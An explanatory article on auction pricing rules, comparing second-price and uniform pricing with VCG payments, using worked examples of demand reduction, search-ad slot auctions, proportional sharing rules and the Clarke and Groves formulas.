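# Pricing auctions with several winners: VCG payments compared with second-price rules

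## How the second-price rule works with one winner

A seller who does not know what buyers would pay can hold an auction, which uses their bids to decide who gets what and what each buyer pays. In a second-price auction for a single item, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Economists are interested in this rule because it gives every buyer a reason to bid exactly what the item is worth to them. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments extend this idea to sales with several winners. Each bidder pays the value that everyone else loses because that bidder takes part.

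### Values, bids and surplus

Each bidder in the basic model has a private value for the item, meaning the most it would pay. Only that bidder knows this value, and learning what the others think would not change it. This assumption fits buyers who want the item for different purposes, but it fits wholesalers less well if they all plan to resell in the same retail market, because each one's value is then largely a guess about a resale price the others could also get.

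A bid is the number a bidder reports, which may differ from its value. A bidder's surplus is the value it places on what it receives, minus what it pays. A bidder who pays 9 for an item it values at 10 has a surplus of 1, and a loser who pays nothing has a surplus of 0.

Four properties matter in judging a pricing rule:

- It is truthful if reporting one's real value is a best choice whatever the others report. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy.
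- It is efficient if it selects the outcome with the greatest total value. With one item, that means giving the item to whoever values it most. Payments drop out of the total, since the seller gains what the buyer hands over.
- It is individually rational if no truthful bidder expects to lose by taking part.
- It has non-negative payments if it never pays a bidder.

*Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, by Noam Nisan, starts with two simple rules that miss these targets. If the seller gives the item free to whoever reports the highest value, everyone exaggerates. If the winner pays its own bid, an honest winner gets zero surplus, so bidders bid below their values, and how far below they should go depends on what their rivals will do.

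William Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) works out how much bidders should shade their bids in a simple case. Suppose there are N bidders and each one's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If everyone else follows the same formula, a bidder does best to bid (N − 1)/N times its value. With three bidders that is two thirds, so a bidder with a value of 0.9 bids 0.6. The formula relies on every bidder knowing how the others' values are distributed and working out the same answer. When bidders' values are distributed differently, they shade by different amounts, and the item can go to someone who values it less than a rival does.

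### A sale with values of 10, 9 and 8

Vickrey noticed that an ordinary open auction avoids the problem. If bidders A, B and C value the item at 10, 9 and 8, C drops out when the price reaches 8, B drops out at 9, and A takes the item for about 9. The second-price rule gets the same result from sealed bids. If all three bid their values, A wins, pays B's bid of 9 and has a surplus of 1, while B and C pay nothing and have a surplus of 0. The item goes to the bidder who values it most, nobody loses by taking part, and the seller pays nobody. The remaining question is whether bidders have reason to bid their true values.

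Vickrey argued that a bidder gains nothing by bidding below or above their true value. Underbidding cannot lower the price a winner pays, because a rival's bid sets that price. It can only make the bidder lose an item that was worth winning. Overbidding can add wins, but only at prices above the bidder's value. The table applies this to the three bidders, changing one bid at a time and leaving the other two truthful.

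| Bidder | Changed bid | Result | That bidder's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (value 10) | 15 | A wins and pays 9 | 1, as before |
| A (value 10) | 9.50 | A wins and pays 9 | 1, as before |
| A (value 10) | 8.50 | B wins and pays 8.50 | 0 instead of 1 |
| B (value 9) | 5 | A wins and pays 8 | 0, as before |
| B (value 9) | 11 | B wins and pays 10 | −1 instead of 0 |
| C (value 8) | 11 | C wins and pays 10 | −2 instead of 0 |

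The general proof compares a bidder's value, v, with the highest bid among its rivals, p. Any bid above p wins and yields v − p, and any bid below p loses and yields 0. If v is greater than p, the bidder wants to win, and bidding v wins. If v is less than p, the bidder wants to lose, and bidding v loses. If v equals p, winning and losing both yield 0, so it does not matter to the bidder how the auctioneer breaks the tie.

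The proof holds even if the rivals bid dishonestly or foolishly. If B bids 12 by mistake, A still does best to bid 10 and lose, since winning would cost it 12. Other bids can do as well as the truthful one, and in the table A gets the same surplus from bidding 15 as from bidding 10. But A has to bid without knowing the best rival bid, and every bid other than 10 does worse than 10 for some values of it. A would miss a surplus of 0.25 by bidding 9.50 if the best rival bid were 9.75, and would lose 0.25 by bidding 10.50 if it were 10.25.

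A bidder therefore does not need to study its competitors, which Vickrey counted among the method's main advantages. Other auction formats encourage such research. In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Lawrence Ausubel and Paul Milgrom call it pure waste from society's point of view, since finding the efficient allocation does not require it.

A bid 10 only because its bid would not set the price. It would have bid less if the winner had to pay its own bid, so the seller does not necessarily lose money by charging 9. In Vickrey's example, where values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the seller receives the same average price under both rules. With N bidders, that price is (N − 1)/(N + 1), or one half when there are three. When bidders are not alike, either rule can earn the seller more.

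If the winner paid the third-highest bid, bidding truthfully would not always be the best strategy. If A and C bid truthfully, B could bid 11, win, and pay C's bid of 8 for an item worth 9 to it. B would gain 1 and get the item even though A values it more. Vickrey showed that bidders under a third-price rule would generally bid above their values, by an amount that again depends on their rivals' strategies.

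The argument for truthful bidding assumes that each bidder acts alone and that the seller follows the rules. A could pay B to stay away, which would cut the price from 9 to 8. B would have gained nothing from the auction, so any payment between 0 and 1 leaves both of them better off at the seller's expense. The seller could also cheat by adding an invented bid of 9.99 after opening the envelopes, which would raise the price by 0.99. To prevent this, Vickrey proposed having a trustworthy third party certify all the bids and hand them over together, and showing the winner the bid that set the price.

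### Three ways to describe the price of 9

In the example, A pays B's bid of 9, the next highest. A wins with any bid above 9 and loses with any bid below it. Nisan calls this threshold the critical value, and proves that when bidders either win or lose and losers pay nothing, a rule is truthful exactly when raising a winning bid never makes it lose and each winner pays its critical value. The runner-up's bid is the right price for one item because it is the winner's critical value.

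Online advertising uses the threshold description. Google's help page for advertisers, *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)*, explains that an advertiser pays only the minimum needed to clear certain thresholds and beat the competitor immediately below. Google ranks advertisers by a score that combines the bid with the predicted click rate and other measures. In the page's example, an advertiser with a score of 80 pays just enough to beat a competitor with a score of 50. This only partly resembles Vickrey's auction, because a results page has several ad positions. In *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006) showed that bidding one's true value is not an equilibrium when search engines extend the second-price rule to several positions in this way.

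The price of 9 is also the value that the other bidders lose because A takes part. Without A, B would win the item and the others would have a combined value of 9. With A present, they get nothing, so A pays 9 − 0 = 9. Brown University's *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism* (2025), a set of course notes, uses this calculation to show that the second-price auction is the VCG mechanism for a single good. The same calculation gives a payment of zero for B and for C, because in each case the other two bidders have a combined value of 10 whether or not the loser takes part. A rule based only on "pay the next bid down" would need a separate clause to exempt the losers.

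A reserve price, the lowest amount a seller will accept, already complicates the match. Suppose the seller in the example would rather keep the item than sell it for less than 9.50. B's bid is still 9, but A now has to bid at least 9.50 to win, so it should pay 9.50. The second-price rule gives this price only if the reserve counts as a bid, and the loss to others gives it only if the seller counts among the others, with a value of 9.50 for keeping the item.

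With a single item and no reserve, the three descriptions of the payment give the same price, so any of them will do. When several bidders win, the descriptions can give different prices, and the next bid down may belong to another winner or be an offer for a different quantity.

### Offers that pay only for a click

In online advertising, the item for sale is an ad call, one opportunity to show an advertisement to a user. An offer is an advertiser's proposal to buy ad calls. *VCG Payments for Portfolio Allocations in Online Advertising* (Li, Bax and colleagues, 2015) explains that some advertisers pay for the ad call, while others pay only if the user responds, such as by clicking or buying. To compare the two kinds of offer, the auctioneer estimates the response rate, the probability that showing the ad produces the response the advertiser pays for. The auctioneer then multiplies the bid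 by the response rate to get the offer's expected value per ad call.

Let A, B and C now be advertisers:

- A bids $2.00 per click, and its ad has a response rate of 5%. Its expected value is 2.00 × 0.05 = $0.10 per ad call.
- B bids $3.00 per click with a response rate of 3%, so its expected value is 3.00 × 0.03 = $0.09.
- C bids $0.08 for the ad call, click or no click.

In cents, these are the 10, 9 and 8 of the earlier sale. A wins although B bid more per click, and A's expected payment should equal B's expected value, 9 cents per ad call. But A pays only when someone clicks. At a response rate of 5%, that happens on average once in every 20 ad calls, so each click has to cover 20 × 9 cents:

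price per click = runner-up's expected value ÷ winner's response rate = 0.09 ÷ 0.05 = $1.80.

*Online Learning in Contextual Second-Price Pay-Per-Click Auctions* (2023) uses the same formula, with predicted click rates in place of the true ones. $1.80 is also the lowest bid per click at which A would match B, since 1.80 × 0.05 = 0.09.

Vickrey's argument also applies to bids per click. *Optimized Cost Per Click in Online Advertising* (2024) derives the dominant strategy for an advertiser whose real goal is sales, which is to bid the probability that a click leads to a sale times the gain from a sale. If one click in ten on A's ad leads to a purchase that earns A $20, a click is worth $2.00 and A should bid $2.00. Lowering the bid to $1.70 would cut its expected value to 8.5 cents, and A would lose the ad call to B. If B, whose clicks are worth $3.00 each, raised its bid to $3.50, the bid's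 expected value would rise to 10.5 cents. B would win but pay 0.10 ÷ 0.03, or about $3.33 per click, losing 33 cents on each one.

Bidders still have an incentive to bid truthfully when the estimated response rate is wrong, provided the estimate does not depend on the bid. However, the outcome is no longer guaranteed to be efficient. Suppose A's true response rate is 4% and the auctioneer believes it is 5%. A still wins, pays $1.80 for clicks worth $2.00, and has no reason to change its bid. But its ad is worth only 8 cents per ad call, less than B's 9, and the seller collects 1.80 × 0.04 = 7.2 cents on average instead of 9.

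Even with a perfect estimate, A's offer brings in $1.80 on about one ad call in twenty and nothing on the rest, while C would pay every time. Ranking offers by expected value doesn't account for that difference, which matters to a seller that dislikes risk.

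## Why the runner-up price fails when several bidders win

Suppose the seller with bids of 10, 9 and 8 from A, B and C has two identical units instead of one, and each bidder wants a single unit. A and B win, so the bid just below A's comes from another winner, not a runner-up. If the seller charges each winner the next bid down, A pays 9 and B pays 8. A can then save 1 by bidding 8.50, because it still wins a unit but ranks below B and pays C's bid of 8.

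The seller can avoid this by charging both winners the highest rejected bid, which is C's 8. A and B each win a unit with any bid above 8, and no winning bid affects the price. Therefore 8 is the critical value for both winners, and truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, as it is with one unit.

Uniform pricing sells every unit at the same price. Vickrey showed in 1961 that uniform pricing at the highest rejected bid makes truthful bidding optimal, but he warned that this holds only if each bidder wants at most one unit. Many economists missed the warning, as List and Lucking-Reiley (2000) recount in *Demand Reduction in Multiunit Auctions*, and some recommended uniform pricing for sales of government debt, where bidders want many units.

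### A bidder who wants two units

Now replace A and B with a single bidder, D, who values a first unit at 10 and a second at 9. C still wants one unit and values it at 8. If both bid truthfully, the seller receives the same three bids as before. D wins both units and pays 8 for each:

surplus = 10 + 9 − (2 × 8) = 3.

If D bids 10 for one unit and nothing for a second, the seller has two bids for two units. D and C win one each. The seller rejects no positive bid, so the price is 0:

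surplus = 10 − 0 = 10.

D more than triples its surplus by giving up a unit worth 9, a strategy economists call demand reduction. The seller's revenue falls from 16 to 0, and total value falls from 19 to 18 because C gets a unit that D values more.

D has this opportunity because its lower bid can be the highest rejected bid while its higher bid still wins. A bidder who wants only one unit is never in this position, since its single bid either wins or loses. Winning the second unit costs D 16, of which 8 is for the unit itself and 8 is because the price of the first unit rises from 0 to 8. In the lecture notes *Econ 805*, Quint (2009) compares this with a monopolist, who charges more than it costs to produce another unit because selling that unit would lower the price of all the others.

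D doesn't need to know C's value to see the advantage. Quint works through a case in which the rival's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If D values the units at v₁ and v₂, and bids b for the second one, its expected surplus is

v₁ − b(1 − v₂).

When v₂ is below 1, D's expected profit falls as b rises, so D should bid zero for the second unit. On the scale of the example, with C's value anywhere between 0 and 10, truthful bidding would earn D 9.1 on average, while asking for only one unit would always earn it 10.

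Competition can remove D's incentive to ask for only one unit. Suppose another bidder, E, wants one unit and values it at w, which is less than 8. If D asks for one unit, E's bid sets the price and D's surplus is 10 − w, which is more than the truthful surplus of 3 only if w is below 7. A reserve price of 7 would also stop D from gaining.

Without such pressure, the seller may earn nothing, even when buyers want far more than it has to sell. In another of Quint's examples, there are as many units as bidders, and each bidder would pay $1 apiece for several. If every bidder offers $1 for one unit and zero for the rest, the price is zero. No bidder gains by trying to win a second unit, because that would require outbidding someone else's $1, which would raise the price to $1.

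This example is an equilibrium, meaning that no bidder can do better by changing only its own bids. *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014) proves that when each bidder values every unit equally up to some maximum quantity, then except in special cases, every equilibrium under uniform pricing sometimes gives units to the wrong bidders.

The main alternative in practice is for winners to pay their own bids. That also leads bidders to shade their bids, and Ausubel and colleagues found that either rule can be more efficient or raise more revenue, depending on the bidders. Of 48 countries in a survey they cite, 24 sold government debt at the winners' own bids, 9 used uniform pricing and 9 used both. The US Treasury moved all its marketable securities to uniform pricing in November 1998. Ausubel and colleagues think it did so partly because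 officials knew that second-price auctions can raise more than first-price ones when a single item is sold, and wrongly extended that result to auctions of many items. Large buyers like D are common in the Treasury market, where the top five bidders typically take almost half of an issue.

### Demand reduction in experiments

List and Lucking-Reiley tested the theory at a sports card show in Orlando in June 1998. They ran 164 auctions, each with two identical cards and two bidders, who submitted two bids each. Half of the auctions used uniform pricing, and the other half used Vickrey's rule for several units. Ausubel and Milgrom explain that under Vickrey's rule, a winner pays amounts set only by other people's losing bids. A bidder's second bid therefore cannot raise the price they pay for their first card.

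Second bids on the two kinds of card with a book value of about $70 averaged $16.62 and $30.60 under uniform pricing, compared with $28.82 and $41.77 under the Vickrey rule. For $3 cards the differences were small and not statistically significant, perhaps because so little money was at stake. The two bidders won one card each in 65.2% of the uniform-price auctions and 41.5% of the Vickrey auctions, a difference that demand reduction would produce.

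First bids on the $70 cards were more than $10 higher under uniform pricing, although the theory predicts no difference. The higher first bids roughly offset the lower second bids, and List and Lucking-Reiley found no significant difference in revenue. They could not observe what the cards were worth to each bidder, so they could not show that the extra split sales were inefficient.

A laboratory experiment can settle that point because the experimenter assigns the values. In *Behavior in Multi-Unit Demand Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1999) put people in D's position, with demand for two units, against computer rivals that each bid for one. They found substantial demand reduction, both with sealed bids and with a price that rose until bidders dropped out. People came closer to the theoretical best strategy when the price rose openly.

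Engelmann and Grimm (2007), in *Bidding Behavior in Multi–Unit Auctions*, had pairs of students compete for two units over ten rounds. Each student had a random value between 0 and 100 that applied to both units, so the efficient outcome always gave both to the same student. In the open uniform-price auction, students stopped bidding for a second unit 33 times while the price was still zero. Three of the ten pairs did so almost every round. With sealed bids, it happened 9 times, all by the same student.

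The student with the higher value got 74% of the units in the open uniform-price auction, 81% in the sealed one and 82.5% under the sealed Vickrey rule. The last two figures are too close to show a difference, partly because students did not always bid truthfully under the Vickrey rule either. Nearly 40% of their first-unit bids under that rule were more than one point above their value, though usually not by much. Demand reduction did the most harm in the open auction, where bidders could see each other drop out and could respond. The same two students also met ten times in a row, which made cooperation easier.

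The card and laboratory auctions both had very few bidders, which makes the incentive to reduce demand strongest. *Demand reduction in a multi-unit auctions with varying numbers of bidders* (Reiley, List and Engelbrecht-Wiggans, 2004) reports a follow-up with baseball cards, in which demand reduction became much smaller and harder to detect as the number of bidders grew. That fits the example above, in which one more bidder with a value above 7 is enough to make D bid for both units.

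### Ad slots and the next bid down

The ad slots near the top of a search results page usually get more clicks than those below. Search engines first sold slots by charging each advertiser its own bid per click, a system that GoTo, later renamed Overture, introduced in 1997. The system was unstable because the advertiser in the top slot wanted to pay only a cent more than the one below, who could then raise its bid by two cents and take the top slot. Advertisers used software to keep up with each other's bids.

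Google replaced this with the generalized second-price rule in February 2002. Advertisers bid per click, the highest bidder gets the top slot, the next gets the second, and each pays the bid immediately below its own. (The example below leaves out Google's adjustment for click rates.) Under this same rule, A had a reason to bid 8.50 for one of two identical units. Slots are not identical, so an advertiser's best bid depends on how much it loses by moving down.

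Edelman and colleagues give an example with two slots that bring 200 and 199 clicks an hour. Three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. If they all bid truthfully, the $10 advertiser gets the top slot and pays $4 per click:

(10 − 4) × 200 = $1,200 an hour.

If it bids $3 instead, it drops to the second slot and pays $2 per click:

(10 − 2) × 199 = $1,592 an hour.

It loses one click and saves $2 on each of the others. The $4 bid is a poor measure of what the top slot is worth to the advertiser below. Moving up would bring that advertiser one extra click an hour, worth $4, yet the rule charges the top advertiser $4 for all 200 clicks, or $800. (The VCG charge would be $402.)

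Truthful bidding can still be optimal if the slots differ enough in clicks. If the second slot brought 100 clicks, the $10 advertiser would earn only $800 there and would stay at the top. Moving down becomes more profitable once the second slot brings more than 150 clicks.

### Where the bids settle

Once one advertiser lowers its bid, the other has a reason to respond. In each row of the table, one advertiser changes its bid and earns more as a result, while the $2 advertiser always bids $2. All amounts except the bids are in dollars per hour.

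| $10 advertiser bids | $4 advertiser bids | Top slot goes to | $10 advertiser earns | $4 advertiser earns | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | $4.00 | $10 advertiser | 1,200 | 398 | 1,198 |
| $3.00 | $4.00 | $4 advertiser | 1,592 | 200 | 998 |
| $3.00 | $2.50 | $10 advertiser | 1,500 | 398 | 898 |
| $2.40 | $2.50 | $4 advertiser | 1,592 | 320 | 878 |
| $2.40 | $2.02 | $10 advertiser | 1,596 | 398 | 802 |

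In the last row, neither advertiser can gain by changing its bid. The $10 advertiser would earn $1,592 in the second slot, slightly less than it earns now. The $4 advertiser would earn $320 in the top slot, because it would have to pay $2.40 per click.

Edelman and colleagues base their defence of the rule on equilibria like this one, with an added condition to rule out some less plausible ones. An advertiser can raise its bid a little, without changing its own price, to make the advertiser above pay more. The advertiser above might respond by lowering its bid so that the two swap places. If the lower advertiser would welcome the swap, it has reason to keep raising its bid, so the bids have not settled. Edelman and colleagues call an equilibrium locally envy-free when no advertiser would want to trade places with the one above at the current prices.

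In the example, that means the $4 advertiser bids at least $2.01. At that price, it would earn 1.99 × 200 = $398 in the top slot, the same as it earns in the second. If it bids more than $2.04, the $10 advertiser would rather move down. So if the $2 advertiser bids its value, the $4 advertiser bids between $2.01 and $2.04, about half its value.

The slots still go to the right advertisers. Edelman and colleagues also proved that, among locally envy-free equilibria, the seller earns the least in the one where payments equal VCG charges, here $800 in total. The seller can therefore expect at least as much as truthful bidders would pay under VCG, though it gets much less than the $1,198 in the first row.

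Hal Varian, an economist at Google, independently found the same kind of equilibrium. In 2006 he compared it with data from Google's auctions and reported that it described the basic properties of the prices "reasonably accurately". The test is indirect because Google sees what advertisers bid but not what a click is worth to them.

The argument assumes that advertisers have learned each other's values and that bids have stopped moving. Edelman and colleagues partly address this with a second model, in which a price rises and advertisers drop out one at a time. This model has a single equilibrium in continuous strategies, again with VCG payoffs, and advertisers don't need to know each other's values. But real advertisers submit bids without watching a price rise. Dütting, Fischer and Parkes point out in *Non-Truthful Position Auctions Are More Robust to Misspecification* that the ordinary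 generalized second-price auction may have no equilibrium if advertisers don't know each other's values.

The same paper gives a separate argument for keeping the rule. A platform has to estimate how much each slot is worth, and if those estimates are wrong, VCG is no longer truthful either. When advertisers know each other's values, the generalized second-price rule has an efficient equilibrium in every case where VCG has one, and in some cases where VCG has none.

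Many advertisers now leave the bidding to software that buys as much value as possible while keeping a minimum return on spending. This software doesn't maximise surplus, so the usual argument for truthful bidding doesn't apply. Dütting, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping*, studied these bidders in shopping auctions, where one advertiser can win several slots for different products. They proved that under both the generalized second-price rule and VCG, an equilibrium can lose up to half of the best possible total value.

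### Which platforms use which rule

The generalized second-price rule is still the dominant format for search ads and for ads on retailers' own sites, according to *Designing Ad Auctions with Targeting Information* (2026). Amazon sells its Sponsored Products ads using a version that adjusts bids for relevance. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) estimates that these ads account for about 78% of sellers' advertising spending on Amazon.

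Google's search auction has moved somewhat away from the textbook rule. Search Engine Land dates Google's randomized generalized second-price auction to 2019. Digiday's *Google’s antitrust trial spotlights search ads on the final day* reports that the US Justice Department said at the trial that this auction randomly swaps two bids, so that the lower one counts as the higher. With such swaps, an advertiser can't count on keeping a slot by outbidding its neighbour by a cent.

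Google executive Jerry Dischler also confirmed in testimony that the company has "pricing knobs or tunings" that can affect search ad prices, according to trial slides from the Department of Justice. Search Engine Journal's *Google Quietly Raised Ad Prices, Court Orders More Transparency* reports that Judge Amit Mehta found Google had used them to raise prices by 5% to 15% at a time, and ordered it to disclose auction changes that could raise advertisers' costs. The equilibrium calculations above assume that advertisers know how the seller sets prices, so they are less reliable for an auction with hidden adjustments.

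Platforms that sell space on other companies' websites and apps have mostly switched to first-price auctions, where winners pay what they bid. *One Model, Two Markets* (2026) lists Google Ad Manager, Google AdSense, Microsoft Xandr, Magnite, OpenX and PubMatic among them, and gives simplicity and transparency as the reasons. Advertisers on these platforms have to work out how far below their values to bid, which is the problem Vickrey wanted to spare bidders.

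### Shares at one common price

A seller can also divide a sale into fractions, such as shares of a day's ad calls. It might do so to reduce risk, or because bidders value the first part of what they get more than the rest. Every bidder may then receive something, in which case there is no rejected bid to use as a price.

Frank Kelly proposed a simple way to share network capacity in 1997. Each bidder names an amount of money, pays it, and receives a share equal to that amount divided by the total from all bidders. If the payments add up to S, every bidder pays at the same rate of S for the whole resource.

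Suppose A, B and C would value a full day of ad calls at 10, 9 and 8, and value any share in proportion. The efficient outcome is to give A everything, for a total value of 10. To find what happens under Kelly's rule, consider what A gets for a little more money. If its share is x, an extra cent buys it (1 − x)/S cents' worth of the resource, measured as a fraction of the whole. A keeps adding money until the last cent brings it exactly one cent of value:

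10 × (1 − x) = S.

B and C follow the same rule with 9 and 8 in place of 10. The three shares must add up to 1, which gives S = 5.95. A gets 40.5%, B gets 33.9% and C gets 25.6%, for a total value of 9.15.

The factor (1 − x) appears because A's extra money also raises the price of the share A already has, so the more A holds, the less it wants to add. This is the same problem D had, and it leaves too much of the resource with B and C.

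Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that the total value in equilibrium is always at least 75% of the best possible. The total comes close to that bound when one bidder values the whole at 10 and competes with a very large number of bidders who each value it at 5. The strong bidder stops at half, because 10 × (1 − ½) = 5, and the others share the remaining half. The total value is then about 5 + 2.5 = 7.5, out of a possible 10.

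In June 2026, Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, showed how to reduce this loss while keeping one price for everyone. Their method has a setting, α, between 0 and 1:

1. Each bidder reports a single number, θ.
2. The seller acts as if a share x were worth θx^(1−α)/(1−α) to that bidder, and chooses the shares that make the total of these stand-in values as large as possible. (At α = 1, the stand-in is θ times the logarithm of x.)
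3. The seller charges everyone the rate at which that total would grow if there were slightly more to sell.

Each bidder's share ends up proportional to θ^(1/α). At α = 1 this is Kelly's rule. At α = 0.25, a bidder who reports twice as much as another gets sixteen times the share, so more goes to the strongest bidders. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the total value in equilibrium is at least

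(1 + 2√α) / (1 + √α)²

of the best possible, and that no higher guarantee holds for these rules. The table applies their equilibrium conditions to A, B and C.

| α | Shares of A, B and C | Common price for the whole | Total value (best is 10) | Guaranteed share of best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Kelly) | 40.5%, 33.9%, 25.6% | 5.95 | 9.15 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 52.9%, 38.0%, 9.1% | 7.81 | 9.44 | 88.9% |
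| 0.1 | 63.6%, 36.4%, 0% | 8.51 | 9.64 | 94.2% |

Revenue rises too. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that when values are proportional to shares, as they are here, the seller gets at least 1/(1 + α) of what truthful bidders would pay under VCG. In this example, VCG would give everything to A for 9, so the seller is guaranteed at least 8.18 when α = 0.1.

The guarantee approaches 100% as α approaches 0, but it does not hold at 0. At 0, the rule becomes a first-price auction in which the highest bidders split the resource equally. Suppose each of ten bidders values a tenth of the resource at 1 and has no use for more. Sharing it equally among all ten would create a total value of 10. But in one equilibrium, two bidders offer 1, the other eight offer nothing, and the two winners take half each, for a total value of 2.

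Caragiannis and colleagues also simulated bidders that adjusted their reports by trial and error. With ten similar bidders, α made almost no difference to total value. With one strong bidder and nine weak ones, average total value was 0.50 at α = 1 and 0.92 at α = 0.1, out of a best possible total of about 0.95. The 0.50 is less than the 75% of the best total guaranteed in equilibrium, probably because the bidders were still learning or had a limited set of bids to choose from. The simulation may therefore overstate how badly Kelly's rule performs once bids settle.

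None of these sharing rules makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy, and their guarantees hold only if the bidders reach an equilibrium. VCG payments do make truthful reporting a dominant strategy, but each bidder has to report its value for every possible share, and two bidders may pay different unit prices for the same resource.

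## The VCG charge: paying for the value others lose

Under uniform pricing, D wanted two units but did better by asking for one, because its second bid raised the price of its first unit. VCG payments remove this incentive to underbid. When D, who values the units at 10 and 9, takes both, C goes without a unit it values at 8. D therefore pays 8 in total and keeps a surplus of 10 + 9 − 8 = 11. If D asks for only one unit, C loses nothing and D pays nothing, but D's surplus is 10, which is 1 less than if it bids truthfully.

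### How the seller works out the charge

1. Each bidder reports a valuation, which lists what every possible outcome would be worth to it. An outcome is a complete account of who gets what.
2. The seller chooses the outcome with the greatest total reported value.
3. For each bidder in turn, the seller sets that bidder's report aside and finds the greatest total the others could have had.
4. The seller charges the bidder this amount minus what the others get in the chosen outcome.

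With D and C, there are three ways to hand out both units:

| Outcome | Value to D | Value to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D gets both | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| One each | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| C gets both | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The seller gives both units to D. Without D, the best total for the others would be C's 8. With D, they get 0, so D pays 8 − 0 = 8. Without C, D would still get 19, so C pays nothing.

Computing VCG payments takes one optimisation with everyone included and one more with each bidder left out, or n + 1 for n bidders (Lahaie and Lubin, 2026, *Iterative Vickrey Auctions via Linear Programming*). The seller may also rule out some outcomes in advance. Ausubel and Milgrom give the example of a government that limits how much radio spectrum one company can own, and note that such limits do not essentially change the theory.

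### The Groves formula and Clarke's choice

Write bᵢ(ω) for the value that bidder i reports for outcome ω, and ω* for the outcome the seller chooses. A Groves rule charges bidder i

pᵢ = hᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(ω*),

where the sum covers all the other bidders, and hᵢ is any amount that depends only on their reports. The formula credits each bidder with everything the others get, then takes back hᵢ.

If hᵢ were zero for everyone, the seller would never collect anything. In the two-unit sale, it would give D both units and then owe C 19, the value D gets. Clarke's choice avoids this by setting hᵢ to the most the others could have had without the bidder:

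hᵢ = max over ω of Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(ω).

A Groves rule with this choice is the VCG mechanism. Its payments are never negative, because the others could also have had the chosen outcome, so their best possible total is at least as large as the total they get.

### Why truthful reporting is a dominant strategy

Let vᵢ be bidder i's true valuation. Its surplus is then

vᵢ(ω*) − pᵢ = [vᵢ(ω*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(ω*)] − hᵢ.

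The bidder cannot change hᵢ, so its report matters only through the outcome the seller picks. The bidder wants the outcome that maximises the bracket, while the seller picks the outcome that maximises bᵢ(ω) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(ω). If the bidder reports bᵢ = vᵢ, the two sums are identical, so the seller picks the outcome the bidder wants and no other report can do better.

As with a single item, this holds even if the others' reports are false or careless.

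With Clarke's choice, a truthful bidder's surplus is the greatest total value with the bidder present minus the greatest total without it. D's surplus is 19 − 8 = 11, and C's is 19 − 19 = 0. Brown University's notes also describe the charge as the bidder's full value minus a rebate equal to what the bidder adds to the total. D's charge is therefore 19 − 11 = 8.

In an auction, a bidder cannot reduce the total value by taking part, because the seller could always give it nothing and leave everyone else's allocation unchanged. A truthful bidder therefore never loses money, as long as it values no outcome below zero.

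### What Vickrey, Clarke and Groves each contributed

Vickrey described the charge in 1961 for identical units. He imagined a public agency that buys a commodity from every producer and resells it to every consumer. For its rth unit, a buyer pays the price that would have cleared the market if that buyer had demanded only r units. If D had demanded only one unit, there would have been enough for everyone and the price would have been 0, so D pays 0 for its first unit and 8 for its second. Ausubel and Milgrom give an equivalent rule for bids on separate units. A bidder who wins K units pays the K highest rejected bids of the other bidders.

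Vickrey's agency also paid producers more than the market-clearing price, for the same reason that it charged buyers less. It would therefore lose money, and he thought it "highly doubtful" that such a scheme could ever be justified in full.

Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, deals with goods that everyone shares, where people have a reason to understate what they want and let others pay. Clarke first assigns each person a share of the cost. He then works out how much of the good the group would choose if that person's report were replaced by the assigned share, and charges the person for any change their actual report makes to that amount.

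Suppose three households are deciding whether to put up a street lamp that costs 30, with an assigned share of 10 each. They value it at 20, 6 and 7, a total of 33, so they should build it. But the second and third households would lose 4 and 3 after paying their shares, and without the first household's report they would reject the lamp. Because the first household changes the decision, it pays their combined loss of 7 on top of its share, and still gains 20 − 10 − 7 = 3. *Incentive-based Decentralization* gives the general rule that whoever changes the result of a yes-or-no decision pays the net value that everyone else placed on the opposite result.

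The second and third households still lose, although neither pays an extra charge. The auction's guarantee against losses fails here because the lamp is worth less to them than their share of its cost. Together, the households also pay 37 for a lamp that costs 30. Clarke showed that contributions always cover the cost, and estimated that the excess would be tiny in larger groups. It would be at most 0.05% of the cost with more than ten people whose assigned prices differed by about 10% from the prices implied by everyone else's demand.

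Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, studied a company whose head divides a scarce resource among divisions, using reports from managers who each want more of it. Groves's solution gives each division its own profit plus the profit the head expects the other divisions to make, minus a constant. This is the general formula above, with the constant in place of hᵢ.

Giving every manager a fraction of total profit would also make them want what is best for the company, but then one manager's bad decision would reduce everyone's pay. Under Groves's scheme, each manager's pay depends on the reports the others send, but not on how well the others then run their divisions.

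Groves proved that a manager does best by reporting truthfully if the other managers do too. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, credits the dominant-strategy result to Groves and Loeb (1975) and notes that Clarke had already proved it for preferences described by a single number.

### What the proof assumes

Uniform pricing fails because it lets hᵢ depend on the bidder's own report. If D bids truthfully under uniform pricing, it pays 16 and C gets nothing, so D's h is 16 + 0 = 16. If D asks for only one unit, it pays 0 and C gets a unit worth 8, so D's h is 0 + 8 = 8. Asking for less therefore lowers D's h by 8 but total value by only 1. Under VCG, D's h is 8 in both cases.

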